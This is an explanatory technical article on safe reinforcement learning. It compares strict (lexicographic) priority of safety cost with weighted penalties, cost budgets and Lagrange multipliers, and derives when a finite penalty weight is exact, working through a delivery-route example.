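# Approximating strict priority of safety costs with large penalties, budgets and Lagrange multipliers

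## Strict priority, budgets and penalties defined

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost that records harm or broken rules, and searches for behaviour that earns reward while keeping that cost low. A designer may want to give the cost strict priority, so that the agent makes it as low as possible and uses reward only to choose among the behaviours that do so. Most software instead subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward, or maximises reward while keeping the expected cost within a budget. The solutions to these problems sometimes coincide and sometimes differ widely, so a designer who wants strict priority but has only penalties and budgets to work with needs to know how the problems relate.

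### Reward and safety cost

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, an MDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's behaviour is a policy, written π, which assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy produces a random sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted return:

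R(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward today.

Safety enters as a separate signal. At each step the environment also issues a cost c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, never negative, and the safety cost of a policy has the same form as its reward:

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ]

The two sums can have different discount factors; *Saute RL* (2022), for example, gives the safety cost its own. A simple source of cost is a monitor, software that tracks the run and adds one unit of cost each time the agent breaks a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an architecture of this kind, due to Neufeld, in which labels on each state show whether the agent is violating a norm. Each violation counts as −1, so a value of −3 means three violations, and maximising the value minimises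 the number of violations.

### Three ways to combine them

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks policies the way a dictionary ranks words. Cost comes first, and reward matters only between policies whose costs tie. Let C_min be the lowest cost that any available policy achieves, which need not be zero. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over the policies with C(π) = C_min

A solution is a lexicographic optimum, and R_L stands for its reward.

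A constrained MDP replaces "as low as possible" with "low enough". The designer names a budget d, and the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

This is the most common formulation in the field. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward, which means much of the theory of ordinary reinforcement learning still applies.

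The weighted penalty dispenses with any limit. The designer chooses a number w and solves:

maximise R(π) − w·C(π)

Here w is an exchange rate, the amount of reward that makes up for one unit of cost. Wachi and colleagues show that if reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − w·c equals the reward value minus w times the cost value. An engineer can therefore give r − w·c to any standard algorithm at each step and change nothing else, which explains much of the method's appeal. This shortcut doesn't work if the discount factors differ.

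Operations research has long made the same distinction in goal programming. FICO's *Goal Programming*, a manual page for optimisation software, describes a "pre-emptive" model, in which goals at one level are "infinitely more important" than goals at the next, and an "Archimedean" model, which minimises a weighted sum of shortfalls.

### A delivery agent with four routes

Suppose an agent delivers parcels and can take one of four routes. A trip breaks a rule at most once, each violation adds one unit of safety cost, and there is no discounting, so a route's safety cost is the probability that a trip on it breaks a rule.

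| Route | Cost C | Reward R | R − 10·C | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5 | 4.8 | |
| 2 | 0.02 | 8 | 7.8 | strict priority |
| 3 | 0.05 | 11 | 10.5 | a budget of 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 14 | 12.0 | a weight of 10 |

Under strict priority, C_min is 0.02. Routes 1 and 2 both attain it, and Route 2 has the higher reward, so Route 2 is the lexicographic optimum and R_L is 8. A budget of 0.05 rules out only Route 4, and Route 3 has the highest reward of the remaining routes. Moving from Route 3 to Route 4 adds 3 to the reward and 0.15 to the cost. With a weight of 10, the added cost subtracts only 1.5 from the objective, so Route 4 is optimal.

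The chosen routes differ tenfold in how often they break the rule, though each is the correct answer to its own version of the problem. A heavier weight would change the last answer. Some problems have an exact weight, a finite w at which every optimum of the penalised problem is also an optimum of the original one.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) draws the same contrast with a path-planning problem. An agent has to reach a target, and an unsafe region lies near the direct line. The lexicographic solution goes round the region. In the paper's illustration, the penalty produces a shorter path that cuts through part of it. A constraint on risk produces the detour if the limit is zero and the shorter path if the limit is looser.

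### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Budgets and penalties look like different tools, but the usual way of solving a constrained MDP turns the budget into a penalty. The Lagrangian is the function

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is a number that is zero or positive. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard recasting of the constrained problem: find the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of the largest value of L over all policies. For any fixed λ the inner task is a plain penalty problem with w = λ, because the term λ·d is the same for every policy and cannot affect the choice between them. The outer task adjusts λ. If the best policy at the current λ goes over budget, λ has to rise; if it stays well under, λ can fall.

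If the delivery agent has a budget of 0.05, the Lagrangian at λ = 10 is largest for Route 4, at 14 − 10·0.15 = 12.5. But Route 4 has four times the permitted cost, so λ must go up. At λ = 50, the values for Routes 1 to 4 are 6.5, 9.5, 11 and 6.5. Route 3 now has the largest value, and its cost equals the budget. So 50 is a possible value of λ*, the multiplier at the optimum, though not the only one in this example.

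A penalty weight and a multiplier therefore play the same part in the objective. A designer who uses a penalty sets the weight w and finds out afterwards what cost results, whereas setting a budget d determines the weight. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces curves of the best achievable reward against the permitted cost for eight simulated robot tasks, using agents trained at 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10. The slope of each curve at a given budget is the extra reward per unit of extra cost. The slopes differed between tasks and between cost limits within one task, so a weight that suits one budget may be wrong for another.

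### When a budget is the same as strict priority

When the budget d equals C_min, the constrained MDP has the same optima as strict priority. No policy has C(π) < C_min, so the constraint C(π) ≤ C_min allows only policies with C(π) = C_min, and both problems maximise reward over the same set. For the delivery agent, a budget of 0.02 allows Routes 1 and 2, and Route 2 is optimal because it has the higher reward.

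With any larger budget, the agent may exceed the minimum cost to gain reward. If it must commit to a single route, a small excess may do no harm: at a budget of 0.03, Route 2 is still the best route that qualifies. If it can randomise between routes, it will always use the excess here. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a constrained MDP sometimes requires a mixture of actions to meet a limit exactly. At a budget of 0.03, the best policy takes Route 3 on one trip in three and Route 2 otherwise, for an expected cost of exactly 0.03 and an expected reward of 9. Even at 0.021, the best policy takes Route 3 once in thirty trips, for an expected reward of 8.1. Strict priority rules out these mixtures, because any use of Route 3 raises the expected cost above the minimum.

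Shakerinava and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. In a finite lexicographic MDP with discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP. In a constrained MDP, the optimal policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

To set d = C_min, a designer must know C_min. If the guess is too low, such as 0.01, the problem has no solution because no route meets the budget, and if it is too high, the solution is a mixture that includes Route 3. Skalse and colleagues make this their main argument for lexicographic methods, which suit a designer who wants a policy as safe as possible but doesn't know in advance what level of safety the environment allows. Their own policy-gradient algorithm nonetheless uses a budget internally. It first optimises the safety objective, records the level reached,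 and then improves the reward while a Lagrange multiplier holds safety near that level. They allow a small tolerance because the Lagrangian theory they use requires a policy strictly inside the constraint, and none exists at d = C_min.

The word "lexicographic" in the name of a method does not settle which problem the method solves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, present a safety-first, reward-second procedure for learning from recorded data. Its first phase minimises cost. Its second phase maximises reward over all policies whose cost stays within a preset budget, with a multiplier that rises when the cost exceeds it. If that budget is larger than C_min, the second phase is a constrained MDP and can give back part of what the first phase gained. On the delivery problem with a budget of 0.05, the first phase would settle on a cost of 0.02 and the second would move to Route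 3. (The method also requires the policy to stay close to the one that generated the data, which may limit the drift.)

### The case for strict priority and the case against

The main attraction of strict priority is that designers don't have to decide how much reward a violation is worth. To set a penalty weight, a designer has to decide how many delivered parcels make up for one trip that endangers a pedestrian, and may have no defensible answer or may think there isn't one. Setting the weight high to be safe doesn't solve the problem either. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes a lexicographic algorithm for continuous action spaces, notes that without such a method, designers with fixed priorities have to assign extreme weights by hand, with no guarantee that the more important objective holds.

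A more principled argument concerns the preferences themselves. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise a critically unsafe outcome with an axiom they call Safety First, under which any gamble with a positive chance of that outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. A single number per outcome cannot express this preference over all possible gambles. Suppose the scale puts the unsafe outcome at −1,000,000, a good delivery at 14 and a poor one at 5. Then a good delivery with a chance of disaster below about nine in a million scores higher than a poor delivery with no such chance. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Anyone who regards the trade as wrong at any odds needs two quantities, with one taking strict priority over the other. Shakerinava and colleagues add that a simpler scalar reward may suffice for one known and fixed environment.

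Strict priority also has an exchange rate, which is infinite. The standard complaint is therefore that a negligible difference in cost overrides any amount of reward. Suppose better measurement puts Route 1's cost at 0.0199 and leaves Route 2's at 0.02. The lexicographic optimum switches from Route 2 to Route 1, and the agent gives up 3 of its 8 units of reward on every trip to avoid one violation in ten thousand trips. It would make the same switch if Route 1 earned nothing. Few people would run a delivery service or drive that way. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives fit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

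Skalse and colleagues tested several algorithms on a large grid with a goal region and scattered unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten. One of their lexicographic algorithms, based on deep Q-learning, had the best safety record but earned no reward. Under strict priority this is the best result in the comparison, although the agent is useless by most other standards. It isn't clear how much of this result comes from the objective and how much from the learning method, since two other lexicographic algorithms in the test earned the most reward of any constrained method, with a safety record similar to that of two of the rivals that used explicit limits.

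Another objection to strict priority favours budgets. Spoor and colleagues repeat an observation by Ray and colleagues (2019) that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that once a system meets its threshold, reducing cost further does not make it safer. Where that holds, strict priority gives up reward without improving safety. This seems plausible for a limit on the torque in a robot's joint, where the engineer has chosen the limit so that everything below it is harmless. It is much less plausible when each unit of cost is a separate injury or broken rule, because then a cost of 0.02 is better than 0.05.

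The usual reply to the complaint about negligible differences is to add slack. The designer names a small amount τ and treats every policy within τ of the lowest cost as tied with it:

maximise R(π) over the policies with C(π) ≤ C_min + τ

With τ = 0.001, Routes 1 and 2 tie again despite the revised measurement, and Route 2 is chosen because it has the higher reward. Similar tolerances appear elsewhere in the literature. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) credits Wray and colleagues with a version that allows a specified loss in the higher-priority objectives, and FICO's software lets the user set the permitted deviation from the first optimum as a percentage or an absolute amount.

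Formally, slack turns strict priority into a constrained MDP with d = C_min + τ, and within the slack the agent will again accept more cost for more reward. Unlike a fixed budget, this limit moves with the lowest cost the environment allows. If roadworks raised the violation probability of every route by 0.04, no route would meet the old budget of 0.05. An agent with a slack of 0.03 could still choose Route 3, because the new minimum is 0.06 and Route 3, now at 0.09, is exactly at the limit. Choosing τ is a practical decision about how large a difference in harm the designer is willing to ignore.

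### Discounted cost and the chance of a violation

An agent that gives a cost strict priority minimises whatever that cost measures, and a discounted count of violations does not measure the probability of ever committing one, because later violations count for less. Suppose one policy has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a rule at the first step, and another has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, their discounted costs are 0.02 and about 0.018. An agent that gives discounted cost strict priority must choose the second policy, however much reward the first offers, even though the second is two and a half times as likely to break the rule.

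*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates discounting to a run of random length. A discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum over a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, which at γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps on average. For an agent that will operate for thousands of steps, minimising discounted cost therefore amounts to minimising violations in a run that will probably stop early. For runs of fixed length, this part of the discrepancy disappears as γ approaches 1.

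Even without discounting, ranking policies by their expected number of violations can differ from ranking them by their probability of any violation. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of ten violations has an expected count of 0.1, while one with a 5 per cent chance of a single violation has an expected count of 0.05. The second policy has the lower expected cost but the higher probability of some violation. A low expected count does guarantee a low probability, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected undiscounted number of visits to unsafe states (Wachi and colleagues). *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also states that constraints on cumulative cost and on the probability of violation are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost can make a bound on the first imply a bound on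 the second.

Sources differ on whether the cumulative form is the stricter of the two. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as more lenient, which seems at odds with the inequality from Wachi and colleagues. The answer depends on whether the limit applies to the total number of violations or to the average per step. If the expected total over 100 steps is at most 0.01, the chance of any violation is at most 1 per cent. The same limit on the average per step allows an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation at every step, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in the run.

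The measures agree when the cost is zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an episode's cumulative cost is zero exactly when no state in it violates the rule, and a positive discount factor does not change that. So if some policy never breaks the rule, C_min is 0, and every policy that attains it also has zero probability of a violation. The choice of measure matters when C_min is above zero, as it is for the delivery agent, or when the agent does not attain the minimum. A designer who cares about the probability of any violation can make the cost equal that probability by counting only the first violation in each run and not discounting it.

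## Checking whether a finite weight can be exact

Once the cost measures the right thing, the designer can check whether any finite penalty weight reproduces strict priority. For the delivery agent, any weight above 100 leads to Route 2, the lexicographic optimum. In other problems no finite weight works, and one ratio distinguishes the two cases.

### The slope test

Let π_L be a lexicographic optimum. Its cost is C_min and its reward is R_L, so any policy that earns more than R_L has a cost above C_min. For a policy π with positive excess cost, the ratio

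(R(π) − R_L) / (C(π) − C_min)

gives the extra reward that π earns for each unit of excess cost. On a graph with cost along the bottom and reward up the side, it is the slope of the line from π_L to π. Let K be the supremum of these slopes, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds, or infinity if they grow without limit.

Every weight above K is exact. To see why, take a policy with excess cost e > 0. Its reward is at most R_L + K·e, so if w > K,

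R(π) − w·C(π) ≤ R_L + K·e − w·(C_min + e) < R_L − w·C_min

The last expression is the penalised value of π_L, so no policy with excess cost can be optimal. The remaining policies all have cost C_min and therefore the same penalty, so the optimal ones are those with the highest reward, which are the lexicographic optima.

No weight below K is exact. If w < K, some policy has a slope above w. Its extra reward exceeds its extra penalty of w·e, so it scores higher than π_L and therefore higher than every other policy of minimum cost. If K is infinite, no finite weight is exact.

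In the delivery problem, Route 3 has a slope of 3/0.03 = 100 and Route 4 has a slope of 6/0.18, or about 33. Route 1 has no excess cost, so it doesn't count, and K is 100. At a weight of 101, Route 2 scores 5.98 and Route 3 scores 5.95. At 99, the scores are 6.02 and 6.05, so the agent takes Route 3. Route 3 sets the threshold, even though Route 4 is more dangerous, because Route 3 offers a moderate gain in reward for a small excess cost.

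The argument works for any set of policies, finite or infinite, that has a lexicographic optimum. But K depends on C_min and R_L, which a designer would get by solving the strict-priority problem. The test is therefore more useful for showing whether an exact weight exists than for finding one, and a designer who needs a number usually has to use an upper bound on K.

### The same condition as a Lagrange multiplier

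*Exact Regularization of Convex Programs* (Friedlander and Tseng, 2006) arrives at the same boundary from convex optimisation. Its problem has two stages. The first minimises a convex function f over a closed convex set, and the second uses another convex function φ to choose among the minimisers. The one-step shortcut is to minimise f + δ·φ with a small positive δ. The paper's symbols translate as follows.

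| Friedlander and Tseng | Strict priority |
|---|---|
| f, the function to minimise first | safety cost C |
| φ, the function that selects among the minimisers | minus the reward, −R |
| p*, the lowest value of f | C_min |
| δ, the weight on φ | 1/w |

Minimising C − δ·R gives the same policies as maximising R − (1/δ)·C, so a small δ corresponds to a large penalty weight.

The second stage maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C_min. A Lagrange multiplier for this problem is a number μ* ≥ 0 such that π_L maximises R(π) − μ*·(C(π) − C_min) over all policies, including those with excess cost. The theorem is that the one-step problem is exact for all large enough weights if and only if such a multiplier exists. The one-step problem and the second stage then have the same optimal policies for every weight w above μ*.

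The proof is short. Suppose μ* exists, take any larger w, and split the penalised objective in two:

R − w·C = (R − μ*·C) − (w − μ*)·C

The lexicographic optimum maximises the first part because μ* is a multiplier, and the second part because it has the lowest possible C. Any other optimum must match it on both parts, so it also has cost C_min and reward R_L.

Conversely, suppose that at some weight w₀ an optimum of the penalised problem has cost C_min. All policies with that cost incur the same penalty, so none of them has a higher R, and this policy is a lexicographic optimum. It also maximises R − w₀·(C − C_min) over all policies, so w₀ is a multiplier and every larger weight is exact. For example, if a designer knows that C_min is zero, and the true optimum at a weight of 500 has zero cost, then every weight above 500 is exact.

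Multipliers and slopes describe the same condition. The definition of μ* requires R(π) − R_L to be at most μ* times the excess cost for every policy, which holds exactly when μ* is at least K. A multiplier therefore exists when K is finite, and the smallest one is K itself (or zero, if K is negative). Describing the condition in terms of multipliers is useful because optimisation theory has many results on when they exist. The most familiar of these, Slater's condition, requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, so it cannot be applied when the limit is C_min.

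At a weight equal to the smallest multiplier, the second part of the split objective vanishes. The lexicographic optimum is still an optimum, but costlier policies may tie with it. Friedlander and Tseng give an example in which x is any non-negative number, the cost is x and the reward is −|x − 1|. The minimum cost is at x = 0 and the threshold weight is 1. At that weight, every x from 0 to 1 has the same penalised value. The same kind of tie occurs for the delivery agent at a weight of 100, where Routes 2 and 3 both score 6. If the penalised problem has only one optimum at the threshold, there is no tie and the threshold weight is also exact.

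### Finite decision processes

An MDP with finitely many states and actions, and one discount factor for both reward and cost, always has an exact weight because it can be written as a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function over a region with flat sides. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) set out the standard construction in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. In it, ρ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The expected reward is proportional to the sum of ρ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs, and the expected cost to the sum of ρ(s,a)·c(s,a). Linear equations ensure that the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. Dividing each ρ(s,a) by the total for its state gives the policy.

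The possible values of ρ form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and its corners are deterministic policies. Every other policy is a weighted average of corners, and its reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. Let K′ be the largest slope among the deterministic policies with positive excess cost. A corner with excess cost e has reward at most R_L + K′·e, and a corner with no excess cost has reward at most R_L. Averaging these inequalities shows that no policy has a slope above K′. So K = K′, which is finite because it is the maximum of a finite list.

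If reward and cost have different discount factors, each needs its own ρ and the argument no longer holds. Even when it does hold, listing the corners is rarely practical, since a problem with ten states and four actions in each already has more than a million deterministic policies.

Mangasarian and Meyer proved the first result of this kind for linear programs in 1979. They showed that if φ is differentiable, the two problems share a solution once δ is small enough. Friedlander (2005), in *Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, dropped the differentiability requirement, and Friedlander and Tseng strengthened the conclusion from one shared solution to identical sets of solutions. Sherali and Soyster studied the same question for goal programming. *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) covers how to characterise and compute suitable weights, and *Preemptive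 and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) covers how the two formulations relate, including counterexamples. The one-step approach still requires finding suitable weights. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018) present it as the alternative to solving a series of linear programs, one for each priority.

We can know that a finite threshold exists without knowing its size, which may be very large. Friedlander computed the threshold for 26 linear programs, using the sum of the absolute values of the variables as φ. Converted to penalty weights, the thresholds range from about 1 to about 700,000. These were not reinforcement-learning problems, and the figures depend on the units of each objective.

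He also found no way to compute the threshold without solving both stages first. As a check that takes less computation, he passes on Lucidi and Mangasarian's suggestion to solve the problem with successively smaller values of δ and trust the answer when it stops changing. The delivery problem shows how this can fail. Weights of 30, 60 and 90 all lead to Route 3, so a designer who stopped there would trust an answer with two and a half times the minimum cost.

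### Costs that flatten out near their minimum

Continuous actions can make K infinite. Suppose a vehicle chooses a speed x ≥ 0, earns a reward of x, and incurs a cost of x²/2, proportional to the energy of a collision at that speed. The minimum cost is zero, at x = 0, so strict priority keeps the vehicle parked. The penalised objective is

x − w·x²/2

and its maximum is at x = 1/w. A weight of 100 gives a speed of 0.01 and a weight of 1,000 gives 0.001, but no finite weight gives zero. The slope test explains why. The slope at speed x is x divided by x²/2, or 2/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The cost curve is flat at its minimum and the reward line is not, so the first small increase in speed is almost free.

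If the cost were x instead of x²/2, every slope would be 1 and any weight above 1 would be exact. This is because the cost would rise at least in proportion to the distance from the set of minimum-cost choices, a property optimisation theorists call a weak sharp minimum. If the cost rises by at least t per unit of distance, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no slope exceeds L/t and K is finite. Friedlander and Tseng point out that this argument doesn't rely on convexity. They also show that the property is close to necessary. If a smooth cost lacks it on a region with flat sides, and the set of minimum-cost points is bounded, then there is a quadratic reward function for which no finite weight is exact. Linear programs always have the property, which also explains why a finite weight can be exact for finite MDPs.

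Rounding the actions to a grid makes a large enough finite weight exact again, but a finer grid requires a larger weight. If the vehicle can only choose speeds in steps of 0.1, the steepest slope is 2/0.1 = 20, and any weight above 20 keeps it parked. With steps of 0.001, the weight has to exceed 2,000.

A linear cost is no guarantee either if the set of available choices has a curved boundary. Friedlander and Tseng demonstrate this with a cone, the set of points (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₁² ≤ x₂·x₃ and neither x₂ nor x₃ negative. The cost is x₃, and the reward is

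−|x₁ − 1| − |x₂ − 1| − |x₃|

The lowest cost is zero. It forces x₁ to be zero as well and leaves x₂ free, so the lexicographic optimum is (0, 1, 0), with a reward of −1. At a penalty weight w, the unique optimum is instead

x₁ = 1/(2(1 + w)), x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1/(4(1 + w)²)

which approaches (0, 1, 0) as w grows and never reaches it. Moving x₁ from 0 to a small value t raises the reward by about t, and because of the curved boundary it raises the cost by only t². The slope is therefore about 1/t. Making the reward smooth and strongly concave does not help: they give such a version of the example, and exactness fails there too.

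### Softmax and neural policies

Most reinforcement-learning software searches only the policies that a parameterised function can produce. A softmax policy, for instance, gives every action a positive probability. A softmax delivery agent therefore never takes Route 2 with certainty, and its cost can get arbitrarily close to 0.02 but never reach it. No softmax policy is lexicographically optimal, whatever the weight. The threshold still matters because it determines which route training moves the policy towards. With a weight above 100, the penalised objective keeps improving as the probability of Route 2 approaches one; with a weight between 20 and 100, the same is true of Route 3.

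An entropy bonus is more damaging, because with it the best policy still sometimes takes Route 3 at every finite weight. Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a term α·H to the reward, where H measures how random the policy is. The best policy then takes Route 3 and Route 2 in the ratio exp((3 − 0.03·w)/α). With α = 1 and a weight of 200, twice the threshold, it takes Route 3 about once for every twenty trips on Route 2. If a designer counts the bonus as part of the reward, K is infinite, because the entropy gained per unit of added cost grows without bound as the probability of taking Route 3 approaches zero.

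Neural networks also share parameters between states, and this can make K infinite even in a finite MDP. Suppose an agent passes two junctions on each trip, breaks a rule unless it turns left at the first and right at the second, and earns one unit of reward for every left turn. If the agent can choose separately at each junction, the minimum cost is zero, turning left twice gains one unit of reward for one unit of cost, and K is 1. Now suppose the network receives the same input at both junctions and so turns left with the same probability p at each. The cost is

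1 − p·(1 − p) = 3/4 + (p − 1/2)²

with its minimum at p = 1/2, where the curve is flat. The reward is 2p. At a weight w of 2 or more, the optimum is p = 1/2 + 1/w, and no finite weight brings p down to one half. This is the speed example again, produced by the network's inputs in a problem with two actions and no continuous choice.

Milosevic and colleagues make the general point that the linear program cannot be used when a function approximator represents the policy, and that the boundary of the allowed set is then typically curved and nonconvex. The slope test still applies to the policies the network can represent, but the proof that K is finite does not.

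Training may also stop at a local optimum, whereas exactness as defined so far concerns only global optima. Dolgopolik (2020), in *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II*, calls a penalty completely exact if the penalized and constrained problems also have the same local optima and stationary points. His sufficient conditions don't require convexity. The main ones are that the objective changes at a bounded rate and that, from every point that violates the constraint, the penalty term can be reduced at a rate above a fixed positive number. For strict priority, the penalty term is the excess cost. In the junction example, it falls at a rate of 2·|p − 1/2|, which approaches zero near the minimum, so the second condition fails. Nobody is likely to verify this condition for a deep network.

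### Hinge penalties for a budget

Designers who want to enforce a budget d can also use a hinge penalty, which charges only for cost above the budget:

maximise R(π) − κ·max(0, C(π) − d)

Milosevic and colleagues prove that this penalty is exact for the constrained problem whenever κ exceeds λ*, provided that the reward is concave, the cost is convex and some policy is strictly inside the budget. The proof resembles the slope argument. Let π* be the best policy within the budget. Any policy over budget scores strictly less with κ than with λ*, and its score with λ* is its value in the Lagrangian. π* maximises the Lagrangian, and its value there is R(π*) because either λ* is zero or π* uses the whole budget. Every policy over budget therefore scores below R(π*).

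At a budget of 0.05, any number from 20 to 100 serves as λ* for the delivery agent, so every κ above 20 is exact. Setting κ equal to λ* is not enough in general. For example, at κ = 20, Route 4 scores 14 − 20·0.15 = 11 and ties with Route 3. Milosevic and colleagues' theorem for their own training update allows equality, but their general proof covers only the strict case. Unlike a plain penalty, a hinge has no upper limit on its weight. With κ = 1,000 the agent still takes Route 3, whereas a plain weight of 1,000 would push it to Route 2. A hinge can also make one particular mixture of routes the only best choice. At a budget of 0.03, any κ above 100 makes the agent take Route 3 on exactly one trip in three. A plain weight of 100 leaves that mixture tied with every other mixture of Routes 2 and 3, and any other plain weight rules it out.

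No policy has a cost below C_min, so at the tightest budget, d = C_min, the hinge term max(0, C(π) − C_min) always equals C(π) − C_min, and the hinge objective equals the plain penalised objective plus a constant. Slater's condition fails at this budget, so the result from Milosevic and colleagues doesn't apply, but Friedlander and Tseng's theorem on exact penalties does. That theorem requires only that a multiplier exists, which in this case means that K is finite.

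The hinge penalty needs its corner to be exact at a finite weight. A penalty on the square of the overrun is flat at the edge of the budget, so the first small overrun adds almost no penalty, as with the first small increase in speed. With a budget of 0.03 and a penalty of 10,000 times the squared overrun, the best mixture of Routes 2 and 3 still has a cost of 0.035. Friedlander and Tseng note that a squared penalty is exact only if the multiplier is zero, which means the constraint was redundant.

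Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, present a deep-learning algorithm that applies a linear penalty to small overruns and a squared one to large overruns. They prove that a finite weight above the largest multiplier is enough when the penalty is purely linear. For the general mixture, they prove only that the policies approach a solution as the weight grows without bound. Both results assume that training finds the global maximum at each weight, which deep reinforcement learning rarely ensures.

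### One environment or all of them

Every fixed finite MDP with a shared discount factor has an exact weight, but no single weight is exact for all such MDPs. These claims are compatible, though it is easy to mistake one for a refutation of the other.

The revised measurement that made Route 1 the lexicographic optimum is enough to show the second claim. With that measurement, Route 2 gains 3 units of reward for 0.0001 of excess cost, so K rises from 100 to 30,000. If the cost gap between the routes were a smaller number g, K would be 3/g. Any weight a designer fixes in advance is therefore too small for delivery problems with a small enough gap.

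Shakerinava and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a single number if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The other two axioms apply when p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r. Transitivity then requires that p is at least as good as r, and Continuity requires that some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

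Strict priority violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. Let p be a good delivery, q a poor one and r a disaster. Under Safety First, p is better than q, but a mixture of p and r with any chance of r is worse than q, so no mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. The objective R − w·C is the expected value of a single number, so it satisfies Continuity at every finite w. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by vectors of numbers compared in lexicographic order.

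A budget departs further from the standard theory, because constrained MDPs violate Independence as well as Continuity, as Shakerinava and colleagues report from earlier work. In the delivery example, a budget of 0.05 makes Route 3 acceptable and Route 4 unacceptable. If Route 2 replaces nine trips in ten in each case, both mixtures are within the budget, at costs of 0.023 and 0.038, and the one with Route 4 is now better because it earns 8.6 instead of 8.3. Under strict priority, Route 3 ranks above Route 4, and the mixture with Route 3 still ranks above the mixture with Route 4.

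The axioms apply to every conceivable gamble, including those with arbitrarily small chances of disaster. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the lowest cost and the next lowest, and a large enough finite weight makes that gap outweigh any difference in reward. Shakerinava and colleagues can therefore concede that a scalar reward may suffice for one known and fixed environment without contradicting their theorem.

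Whether a weight stays exact depends on how the environment changes after the weight is set. The roadworks that raised every route's violation probability by 0.04 would leave K at 100, because K depends only on differences between routes. A change that breaks a tie between two routes can multiply K by hundreds, as the revised measurement did. One weight can work for a whole family of environments if every positive excess cost in the family is at least some fixed positive amount and the possible gain in reward is bounded. Deterministic environments with undiscounted whole-number counts of violations meet the first condition, because a policy that makes no random choices either matches the minimum count or exceeds it by at least one.

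## Choosing the size of the penalty weight

A designer who cannot calculate K, the steepest slope, needs an upper bound on it, and any weight above that bound is exact.

### Reward range divided by cost gap

The simplest bound treats the top and bottom of the slope separately. No policy can gain more over R_L than the difference between the highest and lowest attainable rewards, R_max and R_min. No policy with excess cost can have less of it than g, the gap between C_min and the next lowest cost. Any weight with

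w > (R_max − R_min) / g

is therefore exact. For the delivery agent, rewards run from 5 to 14 and g is 0.03, so the bound is 300, three times the true threshold of 100. In a finite MDP, g only has to cover the deterministic policies, since no mixture has a steeper slope than all of them.

If the reward at every step lies between r_min and r_max, the discounted total varies by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The gap between the lowest and second-lowest cost is harder to find, because a designer needs to know both values out of what may be millions of policies.

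The gap can also be tiny. Suppose two policies differ only in what the agent does at a level crossing that it reaches on one trip in 10,000, and one of them adds a 1 per cent chance of a violation there. The gap is then one in a million, and the bound for the delivery agent rises to 9 million. Nearly all of that weight is unnecessary. If the riskier action gains one unit of reward at the crossing, it gains 0.0001 per trip on average, so its slope is 0.0001/0.000001 = 100. The bound is loose because it divides the largest gain of one policy by the smallest excess cost of another. Comparing reward and cost from the same decision onward gives a much better figure.

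### Bounding the delay before a violation

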